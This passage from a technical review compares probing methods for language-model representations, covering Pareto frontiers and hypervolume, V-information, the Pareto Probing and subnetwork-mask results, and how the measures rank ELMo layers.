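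If two frontiers cross below the cap, a suitable transformation of the complexity axis can give either one the larger hypervolume. It stretches the range of complexity where that frontier is higher until this range takes up nearly the whole axis. If one frontier dominates the other, no transformation can reverse their order, because the dominating frontier is at least as high everywhere. Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2013), in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, explain that a dominating set always has the larger hypervolume, and they call this property strict Pareto compliance. For probes, this property requires that the frontiers differ below the cap. A larger hypervolume does not imply domination.

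The result also depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Suppose we replace accuracy with −log₂(1 − accuracy), which rises by 1 each time the error rate halves. At complexity 10, A's error rate is half of B's, but from complexity 50 on, it is four times as high. B then has the larger hypervolume for any complexity cap above 70, whereas with plain accuracy the cap had to be above 103.

The lowest accuracy that counts can also affect the result. Measuring area from 0.50 instead of zero removes the same area from A and B. But measuring from 0.70 removes B's simple probe, because points below the reference point's accuracy add no area. B then has the larger area with any cap above about 77.

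The rules optimisation researchers use to set the reference point do not settle the question. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) takes the worst value of each goal among the undominated points and places the reference point a tenth of that goal's range beyond it. For the pooled frontier of A and B, this gives a complexity of 54 and an accuracy of 0.785. The area is then 44 × 0.015 = 0.66 for A and 4 × 0.165 = 0.66 for B. Two probes at opposite ends of a frontier always tie under this rule, because it gives the full range of each goal equal weight.

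Friedrich and colleagues call the reference point arbitrary and note that it makes hypervolumes hard to compare. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting hypervolume without the curves. When frontiers cross, it also helps to report where they cross and which caps give each representation the larger area. For A and B, A is more accurate from complexity 10 to 50, B is more accurate from there on, and B has the larger area when the cap is above about 103.

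### Picking winners from noisy runs

A frontier keeps the best results from many runs, and some of those results are lucky. Suppose that 50 probes of different complexity all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and that the test set has 1,000 words. The measured accuracy of each probe then has a standard deviation of

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013.

If the probes' errors were independent, the best of the five simplest would score about 0.815 on average, and the best of all 50 about 0.828. The frontier would therefore rise with complexity even though complexity made no difference. In practice, probes tend to get the same words wrong, which makes the effect smaller. A representation with more runs also has more chances of a lucky score, so every representation should get the same number of runs.

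Luck can affect the horizontal axis too, because accuracy on shuffled labels varies from run to run. A probe that happens to memorise poorly looks simpler than it is, and picking undominated points favours such probes.

The basic remedy is to train the probes on one set of data, choose the frontier on a second (validation) set, and score the chosen probes on a third (test) set. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model that is undominated on the validation set may be dominated on the test set. Discarding it then uses the test set for selection again, and overestimates the area that a user would get by relying on the validation results. It also rewards a method for submitting as many models as possible, since the best are then selected on the test set.

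Feurer and colleagues instead compute two areas from the models chosen on validation data. The optimistic area uses the models that no other chosen model dominates on the test set. The pessimistic area uses the models that dominate no other chosen model on that set. They tried this out by tuning two classifiers for precision and recall on a credit-risk dataset.

| Classifier and number of settings tried | Validation area | Pessimistic test area | Optimistic test area |
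|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.627 |
| Linear, 200 | 0.633 | 0.586 | 0.599 |
| Random forest, 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 | 0.638 |
| Linear, 500 | 0.634 | 0.564 | 0.592 |

The validation area was too high in all four cases. After 200 settings, the random forest's pessimistic area was larger than the linear classifier's optimistic area, so Feurer and colleagues judged the random forest better by this criterion. They could no longer rank the two after 500 settings, because the ranges overlapped. Trying more settings had raised the forest's validation area but lowered its pessimistic test area.

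For probes, the pessimistic area can be too low. Suppose A also has a probe of complexity 30 that scores 0.82 on validation data but only 0.78 on the test set, while the probe of complexity 10 scores 0.80 on both. Both probes are on the validation frontier. With a cap of 60, the optimistic area is still 0.667, but the pessimistic area is only 0.390 because it leaves out the simpler probe, which is also more accurate on the test set.

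When the complexity of each probe is known exactly, there is a more natural score. For each complexity limit, take the probe that the validation data would select and use its test accuracy. Here that gives

(0.80 × 20 + 0.78 × 30) / 60 = 0.657.

The resulting curve can fall as complexity rises, and the size of these dips roughly indicates how noisy the measurements are. Another option is to average accuracy over the random seeds at each setting before looking for undominated points. This reduces the influence of lucky seeds, but the frontier then describes typical probes rather than the best ones.

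### V-information: a frontier without sampling error

V-information, which limits the predictor to a chosen family V, makes it possible to define the curve that these procedures try to estimate. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* starts from the lowest expected loss that any probe in V can achieve when it predicts a property T from a representation R:

H_V(T | R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(T | R)].

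Let H_V(T | ∅) be the lowest expected loss without any input. The V-information from R to T is the reduction in loss that the representation makes possible:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T | ∅) − H_V(T | R).

The definition requires that if a probe in V outputs a particular set of label probabilities for some input, V also contains a probe that outputs those probabilities for every input. Linear probes with an adjustable constant for each label satisfy this condition, since setting all the weights to zero leaves only the constants. Without constants, zero weights give every label the same probability, and the condition generally fails.

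In a series of nested probe families, such as linear probes of rank at most 1, at most 2, and so on, each family contains all the smaller ones. Enlarging the family can therefore only lower H_V(T | R) or leave it unchanged. If every family includes all constant predictions, each can match the overall label frequencies without any input, so H_V(T | ∅) always equals the ordinary entropy H(T). V-information therefore never falls as the rank limit rises. Plotted against that limit, it forms an idealised frontier in bits, unaffected by random seeds, failed training or chance variation in the test set.

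The requirement that H_V(T | ∅) stay the same is necessary. For example, a property might have two labels, one of which applies to 90% of words, and a family's best probe might predict it almost perfectly from the representation. If the family's constant predictions are all either 50–50 or give almost all the probability to one label, its loss without input and its V-information are both about 1 bit. Adding a constant prediction of 90–10 lowers both to about 0.47 bits, although the larger family predicts just as well from the representation.

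Nesting also removes the need for a numerical complexity scale when one curve is at least as high as another for every family in the series, because the comparison depends only on which family contains which. But not all probe families are nested. An MLP with 10 hidden units cannot reproduce a linear probe of rank 44, and the linear probe cannot reproduce most MLPs, so the theorem does not guarantee which will have the lower loss.

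At the end of the series, V includes every possible predictor, and V-information equals mutual information. The curves for all representations that preserve all information about the input therefore end at the same height and differ only in how quickly they reach it.

With real data, an experimenter can only estimate this curve. If training finds the best fit, the training loss is on average too low as an estimate of H_V(T | R), and the held-out loss of the trained probe is too high. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* bounds the error of estimates based on the training data. With N examples and log-probabilities between −B and B, the error is at most

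4 × (Rademacher complexity) + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The Rademacher complexity here is that of the log-probabilities that the family can assign, so the guarantee is weaker for more flexible families. The other term can also be large. If no probability falls below 1%, N is 100,000 and δ is 0.01, it comes to 0.13 bits. That is as large as the difference between BERT and fastText in the Turkish part-of-speech experiment by Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues.

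In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) used V-information to compare representations directly. They measured similarity by how well a restricted family of maps could reconstruct one layer of an image network from another, and vice versa. They proved that this similarity never falls as the family grows, and tested three nested families: rotations and reflections, the same with uniform scaling, and all affine maps. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained models, the larger family always gave the higher similarity.

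The height of such a curve also depends on the data. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) used conditional probing, which builds on V-information and measures how much a representation adds to a simpler baseline. In a controlled statistical task, the gain in explained variance from a transformer's hidden states fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the test data changed. But the largest possible gain for a linear probe on the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the hidden states still provided about 95% of the available gain.

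## What accuracy–complexity curves have shown

*Pareto Probing* still seems to have the fullest set of accuracy–complexity curves. Pimentel and colleagues used treebanks, which are texts annotated by linguists with parts of speech and dependency trees, in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. They tested four representations (multilingual BERT, fastText, one-hot vectors and random vectors) in all five languages, and two more, ALBERT and RoBERTa, which were trained only on English text, in English. The tasks were part-of-speech and dependency-arc labelling. For each combination of language, representation and task, they trained 50 probes in each of three sweeps (nuclear norm, rank and label-shuffled complexity).

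### Part-of-speech labelling under a norm penalty

The table gives the hypervolumes for part-of-speech labelling when complexity is measured by the nuclear norm, capped at 400. Each hypervolume is the average accuracy over that range. The last row is the plain accuracy of a dictionary lookup, which uses no representation.

| Representation | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
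| BERT | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| fastText | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| One-hot | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| ALBERT | – | 0.93 | – | – | – |
| RoBERTa | – | 0.87 | – | – | – |
| Dictionary lookup | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, some probe on fastText or one-hot vectors is more accurate than every BERT probe at any given limit on the norm, so no BERT probe is on the pooled frontier.

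FastText and the one-hot vectors together dominate BERT, but the one-hot vectors cannot do so alone. A dominating frontier always has the larger hypervolume, and the one-hot vectors' hypervolume is smaller than BERT's in all three languages (0.84 against 0.85 in Basque, for example). The one-hot vectors have the highest accuracy when the complexity limit is tight, but BERT must be more accurate than them at some looser limits, and fastText must be more accurate than BERT there. FastText has a larger hypervolume than BERT in all three languages, but this doesn't show whether it dominates BERT alone, because a frontier can be lower under tight limits and still have the larger hypervolume overall.

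In English, the pooled frontier consists of one-hot vectors for the simplest probes and ALBERT for the rest. In Marathi, BERT has the largest hypervolume.

Because these comparisons use the norm, they depend on the length of the vectors and don't count the training of the one-hot vectors. When the probe's rank is limited instead, BERT has a larger hypervolume than fastText in Basque and Finnish.

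### What a dictionary can do

The dictionary gives each word its most common label in the training data and gives every unseen word the most common label overall. For dependency-arc labelling, it looks up the pair of linked words, or just one of them if the pair is new. Its accuracy on this task is 58–68%.

A linear probe on one-hot vectors learns separate scores for each word, much like a dictionary, so its accuracy should level off near that of the lookup. In all five languages, the one-hot hypervolume for parts of speech is only one to three points below the lookup's accuracy. Since the hypervolume averages accuracy over every norm from 0 to 400, the curve must level off at a low norm and stay nearly flat over the rest of the range.

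The lookup leaves 14 points to gain in English, and not all of them require context. Some of its errors are on words absent from the training data, and fastText's pretrained vectors can help with those because they cover a much larger vocabulary. Finnish, Turkish and Basque words take many endings, so unseen forms are common, which may be why fastText does so well in those languages.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the two labelling tasks are too easy to show how much syntax a contextual model encodes. Besides the lookup, they cited the curves in the third sweep, where networks with little capacity to memorise were as accurate as those with a lot. They also cited the small difference between BERT and fastText, which was hard to reconcile with BERT's large gains on tasks such as question answering.

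The argument fits part-of-speech labelling better than arc labelling. Under the nuclear norm, BERT's hypervolume for English arc labels is 0.87, well above fastText's 0.74. In the other four languages, though, BERT leads by at most 0.04.

### Dependency parsing

As a harder task, Pimentel and colleagues chose full dependency parsing. They took a standard neural parser and removed the recurrent network that normally lets it combine information across the sentence. What remained were two MLPs of the same design, one for a word's role as a possible head and one for its role as a dependent. The parser scores word i as the head of word j by

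score(i, j) = aᵢᵀ W bⱼ,

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the outputs of the two MLPs and W is a trained matrix. A softmax over i turns the scores for each word into probabilities. Accuracy is the share of words that receive the correct head.

The table compares the three tasks under the same complexity measure, accuracy on shuffled labels. Each cell gives BERT's hypervolume first and fastText's second.

| Task | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
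|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech labelling | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Dependency-arc labelling | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.60 |
| Dependency parsing | 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.57 / 0.40 | 0.51 / 0.38 | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.35 |

On parsing, BERT leads by 0.17 in English, 0.13 in Finnish and 0.10 in Basque, but by only 0.04 in Turkish, barely more than its 0.03 lead on arc labels. ALBERT matches BERT in English, and RoBERTa reaches 0.54. The curves also rise with complexity, as expected for a task on which more capable probes do better.

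Marathi is the exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText. Its treebank has only a few hundred sentences. A small training set is easy to memorise, especially when every token has its own vector, so even modest networks on BERT may count as complex. The difference could also be chance, since an accuracy near 50% on a test set of 400 words has a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

The non-contextual vectors give similar results in English. Random vectors reach 0.39, almost as much as fastText, while one-hot vectors reach only 0.32. The one-hot vectors may do worse because training can adjust them, which makes shuffled heads easier to memorise and moves the one-hot probes to the right on the plot.

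### Does the choice of task assume the result?

The argument that the tasks are too easy is partly circular. Pimentel and colleagues call it "a nonsensical result" that simple probes favour one-hot and random vectors over BERT, and they treat BERT's narrow lead over fastText as a sign that something is wrong with the tasks. If a task counts as a good test only when contextual models win on it, their winning is not evidence that they encode more syntax. Parts of speech may be as easy to extract from fastText vectors as from BERT's.

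A dictionary lookup labels 86% of English words correctly, and a flat curve cannot reveal a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. An experimenter could check a task for both problems before comparing any two representations. Parsing does well on the second check, since its curves rise and linear probes are less accurate than MLPs. Pimentel and colleagues gave no lookup score for parsing, but the low hypervolumes of the non-contextual vectors suggest that word identity alone does not help much with it.

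The harder task also didn't always produce the expected ranking. Besides the Marathi result, one-hot vectors again worked best for very simple probes when Pimentel and colleagues measured the parser's complexity by its nuclear norm. The same finding on easier tasks had prompted the search for harder ones, so its cause probably lies less in the difficulty of the task than in what very simple probes can use or in how the norm treats trainable vectors.

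A bigger problem is that this parser has no information about word order when it uses fastText. It scores each pair of words from their two vectors alone, and a word's fastText vector is the same wherever the word appears. In "the dog chased the cat", both tokens of *the* get identical probabilities for every possible head, so the parser must attach at least one of them wrongly. BERT's vectors, by contrast, carry information about position. Hewitt and Manning's baseline of linking each word to the next showed that word order alone helps a lot in this task.

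Some of the gap between 0.57 and 0.40 may therefore reflect information about word position rather than syntax. Testing a seventh representation, fastText plus each word's position, would have helped to separate the two. Without it, the parsing curves support the weaker claim that BERT's vectors make sentence structure much easier to recover than vectors for isolated words do.

### Two kinds of probe on one axis

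Curves can also compare different kinds of probe on the same network. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, did this with BERT-base. Their probe adds no new layers between BERT and the classifier. It removes parts of BERT, looking for a subnetwork that already performs the task. The search works as follows:

1. Give each weight in BERT's encoder, or each block of weights, a trainable number θ.
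2. At every training step, draw a random u between 0 and 1 and compute s = σ((log(u/(1 − u)) + θ)/β), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Stretch s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The result is the mask, which multiplies the weight.
3. Adjust θ by gradient descent to reduce the task loss plus a penalty on the expected share of masks that are not zero. BERT's own weights never change.

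Stretching gives the mask a nonzero probability of being exactly 0 or 1, while the values in between still provide a gradient. A finished mask either keeps or removes a weight, so it takes one bit to describe.

The other probe is an MLP on BERT's last layer, ReLU(LayerNorm(UVᵀx)), where U and V are 768 × r matrices. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and LayerNorm rescales a vector to mean 0 and variance 1 across its coordinates. Both probes end in a head, a trained classifier that outputs the labels.

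Cao and colleagues varied complexity by changing the rank r of the MLP and the number of weights that share a mask. They counted one bit for each mask. Because the right precision is debatable, they drew the MLP's curve twice, at 1 bit and at 32 bits per weight. The counts below follow from these rules.

| Probe | Trained values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One mask per weight matrix | 72 | 72 |
| One mask per neuron | 55,296 | 55,296 |
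| One mask per weight | 42.5 million | 42.5 million |
| MLP, rank 1 | 1,536 | 1,536 to 49,152 |
| MLP, rank 768 | 1.18 million | 1.18 million to 37.7 million |

(Cao and colleagues treat all 72 matrices as 768 × 768. In BERT-base, 24 of them are four times that size, so one mask per weight really takes 84.9 million bits.)

The masks dominated the MLP on all three tasks: part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing and finding names of people, places and organisations. In tagging and parsing, they were already highly accurate with 72 bits. The MLP's accuracy dropped steeply at around 20,000 bits. At 32 bits per weight, even the rank-1 MLP takes more than 20,000 bits, so this drop must be on the 1-bit curve.

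Cao and colleagues also tested both probes on networks with random weights, to see how much each probe could learn by itself. They used one mask per neuron and the full-rank MLP. The scores are accuracy for tagging parts of speech, the share of words with the correct head and relation for parsing, and F1 (which combines precision and recall) for recognizing names.

| Task and probe | Pretrained BERT | Random encoder, pretrained word vectors | All weights random |
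|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, masks | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Parts of speech, MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Parsing, masks | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Parsing, MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Names, masks | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names, MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

The masks scored higher than the MLP on pretrained BERT in every comparison, by 10 points on parsing. The paper also claims that the masks learn less on their own, but the evidence for this is weaker. On random networks, they scored lower than the MLP in three of the six comparisons, and only one of those differences is large. On parts of speech, they scored slightly higher.

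### What the bit count leaves out

A good code can describe the MLP in less than one bit per weight. Voita and Titov's variational code for ELMo1 needed 85 kbits for the weights and labels together, with a probe that started with about two million weights, or under 0.05 bits per weight. At that rate, the full-rank MLP would need about 50,000 bits. The 72-bit masks would still need far fewer bits, but the finer masks would lose much of their advantage unless they too could be compressed.

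The count also omits the head, although training adjusts it in both probes. For 17 parts of speech and 768 coordinates, the head has 13,056 weights, excluding its constants. Even at one bit per weight, that is about 180 times the 72 bits counted for the masks. Adding the same head to both curves shifts them equally, so it can't change which one dominates. But it makes the relative difference in complexity much smaller, because the comparison of 72 bits with 1,536 becomes one of 13,128 with 14,592.

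Because this axis leaves out the head, a linear classifier on unmodified BERT would count as zero bits. That classifier is the obvious baseline for measuring the gain from 72 bits of masks, but Cao and colleagues do not report its accuracy.

The low-rank MLPs are probably worse than this zero-bit baseline because they sit between BERT and the head and discard most of BERT's vector. At rank 1, UVᵀx is a fixed vector multiplied by a single number. LayerNorm then removes that number's magnitude and keeps only its sign. The head therefore receives one of two possible vectors and can predict at most two of the 17 labels. So the MLP curve falls steeply at the simple end partly because of this design. Limiting the rank of the head itself would have been a fairer way to build a simple probe for comparison.

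A mask over a whole pretrained network is simple in the sense that it can memorise very little. A 72-bit mask selects one of 2⁷² networks, but 72 bits are far too few to store arbitrary labels for thousands of words. If such a coarse mask succeeds, it must be relying on what BERT learned, apart from whatever the head contributes. The function it selects is not simple, however, because it runs through twelve layers of pretrained weights, and the 72 bits describe none of that computation. In the coding game behind codelength, the receiver of a mask needs the sentences and BERT itself, while the receiver of an MLP probe needs only BERT's output vectors.

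The two probes also measure different things. The MLP tests what BERT's last layer contains, whereas the mask changes the vectors BERT computes. Cao and colleagues consider this a strength because the probe uses the entire model. They also cite earlier work in which masks alone adapted an image classifier to new tasks, so a mask with enough bits can give a model a new ability as well as reveal one it already has.

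Some of the masks' advantage may come from their access to lower layers. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so masking the upper layers mostly passes on the vectors from below. Cao and colleagues found that the surviving weights for parts of speech were concentrated in lower layers than those for parsing, and those for names were higher still. An MLP probe could also choose among BERT's twelve layers, which would add log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, to its complexity. Comparing the masks with such a probe would show how much they gain from anything beyond the choice of layer.

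### Curves for newer language models

All the representations in these two studies date from 2017 to 2020. No published work seems to have computed a Pareto frontier or hypervolume for probes on a language model released in 2025 or 2026. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, reporting accuracy at several probe sizes for models from 2024.

They trained linear probes to detect whether a short text expresses a concept such as ambition. Another language model wrote the texts in pairs with matching sentence structure, one with the concept and one without, so guessing is right half the time. They shrank the probes by using principal component analysis to keep only the 20, 40 or 80 directions along which the vectors vary most. The table gives accuracy for ambition, in per cent, from the vector of the last token.

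| Model and layer | 20 parameters | 40 | 80 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 1 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 81 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 15 | 74 | 78 | 80 | 91 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 32 | 73 | 84 | 88 | 92 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 1 | 63 | 73 | 81 | 84 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 15 | 77 | 80 | 83 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 26 | 74 | 82 | 86 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer 1 | 65 | 67 | 74 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer 15 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 89 |
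| Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer 24 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 89 |

"All" means 4,096 parameters for Llama, 2,304 for Gemma and 896 for Qwen. The curves cross in every model. In Llama, layer 15 is slightly ahead at 20 parameters, the last layer leads at 40 and 80, and the two are within a point of each other with all parameters. Layer 1 beats layer 15 at 80 parameters but trails it by 10 points with all parameters. Llama's layers could therefore be ranked in three different orders, depending on which probe size was tested.

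Abdelwahab and colleagues write that accuracy gains diminish beyond 80 parameters. That holds for the last layers, but at layer 15 accuracy still rises by 7 to 11 points between 80 parameters and the full vector. In the first layers of Llama and Qwen, the probe on the full vector is less accurate than the one with 80 parameters, so it would not appear on a Pareto frontier.

The parameter count here excludes the projection, which takes 4,096 numbers for each direction in Llama. Leaving it out is defensible because the projection never uses the labels and so cannot memorise them. But the projection does affect what the curve measures, because principal components are the directions of greatest variance, and a concept may lie along a direction with little variance. A late rise in accuracy can then mean that the concept's direction ranks low in variance, even if that single direction would be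 enough to detect the concept.

The task may also be too easy, for the same reason as part-of-speech labelling. On these short texts, a probe on the average of Llama's layer-0 vectors, which contain no context and so act as a bag of words, reached 87%, within five points of the best result in the table.

*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder task. Language models read descriptions of spatial layouts, family trees, metro maps, social interactions and the order of variables, with sentences such as "The ball is left of the plane." The probe extends Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. It applies a linear transformation, after which the distance between two entities' vectors should match their distance in the network of relations, and the direction from one to the other should indicate the type of relation.

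Diego-Simón and colleagues varied the probe's rank from 2 to 1,024 on Llama 3.1 8B. A rank of about 32 was enough for most of the performance in all five domains. In the domain of variable order, rank 2 gave the best score on relation type. Probes on randomly initialised models scored near zero, so the probe alone could not account for the performance. However, the structures were small, with names from a pool of 13, and scores fell as the number of entities grew. Larger structures might need a higher rank.

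Dependency trees would also be hard enough for comparing newer models. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, the highest share of arcs that structural probes recovered ranged from 56% to 67% across 13 language models, in the same English treebank collection that Pimentel and colleagues used.

Other recent sweeps served different purposes. Kantamneni and colleagues drew a Pareto curve comparing sparse autoencoders, rather than probes, for Gemma-2-9B and used it to choose which autoencoders to probe. When they varied the number of features available to a probe, performance usually rose smoothly but jumped suddenly on some datasets. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, varies the hidden width of probes that predict how much of a task remains, and compares the gain from extra width on true labels with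 the gain on shuffled ones.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) shows that a better-chosen probe family can reduce the number of parameters needed for high accuracy. An ordinary linear probe for the board of an Othello-playing model is 99% accurate and has 98,304 weights, with a separate weight vector for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. The structured probe gives each square and each state a short vector and combines them through one shared set of weights. It is also nearly perfect, with 56,582 parameters. Every such probe is also a linear probe, so the reduction comes from a pattern in the weights that the ordinary parameter count doesn't reflect.

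Full sweeps may be rare because many researchers now take linearity for granted. Lee and colleagues counted 447 papers in 2025 that used the term "linear representation hypothesis", up from 149 the year before, and found that a substantial share of the literature relies on the hypothesis to justify linear tools. Researchers who do try a larger probe often try only one. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares a linear probe with an MLP of 256 hidden units at predicting whether a model will succeed, before it starts to answer. The MLP added little or nothing under standard decoding, but on GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort it raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76.

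## Do the measures rank representations alike?

Two measures can agree by ranking representations in the same order, ranking the same one first, or leaving the same ones off the pooled frontier. Someone choosing vectors for a project only needs to know which representation ranks first, but a claim that grammatical information fades from layer to layer depends on the whole order. Checking which representations are off the frontier requires the full curves, because a representation with a middling hypervolume may still have the best probe at some level of complexity.

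A common way to compare two orders is Kendall's τ, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall. Take every pair of representations. Let C be the number of pairs that both measures put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders. For n representations,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. In the version used here, a pair that ties under either measure adds nothing to C or D but still counts in the denominator. For example, if one of the 15 pairs among six representations is tied and the measures agree on the other 14, the score is 14/15, or 0.93. The statistic also doesn't depend on the size of the gaps, so reversing two representations that are 0.01 apart counts as much as reversing two that are 0.30 apart.

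### Two layers of ELMo

Measures agree on a pair of representations if they rank the same one higher. Researchers have used more measures to compare ELMo's two contextual layers on part-of-speech labelling than to compare any other pair.

| Measure and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Accuracy, two-layer MLP | 97.5% | 97.3% | 1 |
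| Variational codelength, two-layer MLP | 85 kbits | 103 kbits | 1 |
| Online codelength, two-layer MLP | 96 kbits | 115 kbits | 1 |
| Surplus description length, two-layer MLP | 2,765 nats | 7,070 nats | 1 |
| ε-sample complexity, two-layer MLP | 237,967 words | 474,838 words | 1 |
| Selectivity, linear | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Selectivity, two-layer MLP | 5.6 | 7.9 | 2 |

The linear figures come from Hewitt and Liang, who scored their probes on development data. The MLP's accuracies and codelengths come from Voita and Titov, who used test data, and its selectivities are calculated from those accuracies on the real and control tasks. Whitney and colleagues measured surplus description length and ε-sample complexity with a target loss of 0.1 nats and about half as many training words.

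The measures that favor layer 1 are not independent. Online codelength, surplus description length and ε-sample complexity all come from the learning curve, so they must agree whenever one layer's curve lies below the other's at every training-set size. The factor of two between the sample complexities is approximate, because each is the first training-set size at which the measured loss fell below the target.

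The differences in set-up do not explain why selectivity disagrees with codelength. Both measures can be computed for the same architectures and data from Voita and Titov's results for ten MLPs. With all ten, layer 1 has the shorter codelength on the real task, but layer 2 has the higher selectivity, by 2.3 to 6.6 points.

The cause is the control task. From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on real parts of speech and by 6.0 points on the control task's random labels, from 71.2% to 65.2%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that probes there rely on it more. If so, layer 2 would have lower accuracy even if it represented parts of speech just as well.

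Selectivity gives a point of control accuracy the same weight as a point of real accuracy, and nothing in the idea of a control task requires that. Suppose the score were

accuracy − w × control accuracy,

so that w = 0 gives plain accuracy and w = 1 gives selectivity. For the linear probe, the two layers tie at w = 0.6/6.0 = 0.1, and layer 2 wins for any larger weight. A representation can therefore gain selectivity by losing information about word identity, without representing grammar any better.

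Selectivity measured in bits, as the control task's codelength minus the real task's, would also favour layer 2. With the variational code, the difference is 385 kbits on layer 1 and 509 kbits on layer 2. With the online code, it is 419 and 602 kbits. The disagreement therefore comes from the subtraction rather than from the choice between accuracy and bits.

Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 is more selective than layer 1 with every probe on both tasks, but the bilinear probe's selectivity on dependency edges was 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. Its real accuracy fell by 5.2 points from layer 1 to layer 2, while its control accuracy fell by only 4.7.

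Selectivity separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. With a one-layer MLP, the untrained recurrent network ranks between the two ELMo layers by accuracy but last by selectivity, scoring 1.6 against the ELMo layers' 4.5 and 8.8. Across these three representations, τ between accuracy and selectivity is −0.33. Belinkov likewise warns that a ranking by accuracy may hold for many probes and still reverse under selectivity.

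### Giving the probe the word's identity

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, tested the explanation from word identity more directly. Instead of subtracting a score for memorising, they gave the probe the information that layer 2 may have lost. The method works as follows:

1. Train one probe on ELMo's layer 0 joined to the layer under study.
2. Train another on layer 0 joined to a vector of zeros.
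3. Subtract the second probe's performance from the first's.

A layer's score then reflects only what it adds to layer 0, and isn't lowered if the layer lacks information that layer 0 already supplies. When the probes are linear and scored by cross-entropy, the difference estimates a conditional form of V-information. The older practice, which the paper calls baselined probing, trains a separate probe on each layer and subtracts layer 0's score.

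| Property | Baselined, layers 1 / 2 (bits) | Conditional, layers 1 / 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 17 labels | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Parts of speech, fine-grained | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Dependency relation | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.13 |

Layer 1 stays ahead on parts of speech, but its lead shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 with the coarse labels and to 0.01 with the fine ones. Hewitt and Liang were therefore right that much of layer 1's advantage comes from access to word identity. But layer 2 still does not beat layer 1 when the probe gets word identity from elsewhere, so layer 2's higher selectivity is poor evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

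The same correction changes the results for RoBERTa's layers. Part-of-speech information seems to decay in the later layers under baselined probing, but under conditional probing, the information that layer 0 does not supply lasts much deeper into the network. The correction made no difference for named entities and sentiment.

### Six representations, three complexity measures

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel et al.) allows a broader comparison because it reports hypervolumes for the same representations under several complexity measures. These are its results for English part-of-speech labelling.

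| Representation | Nuclear norm | Rank | Label-shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| One-hot | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The six representations form 15 pairs. Norm and rank order 13 pairs the same way and one pair, BERT and RoBERTa, in opposite ways. The remaining pair, RoBERTa and fastText, is tied under the norm, so τ = (13 − 1)/15 = 0.80. Norm and label shuffling also order 13 pairs the same way, and the other two pairs are ties, so τ = 13/15 = 0.87.

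These values are high partly because any sensible measure should rank pretrained vectors above random ones, which alone fixes the order of four of the pairs. The other languages have only four representations, and so six pairs. The table gives τ, calculated from the published hypervolumes, for every language and both labelling tasks.

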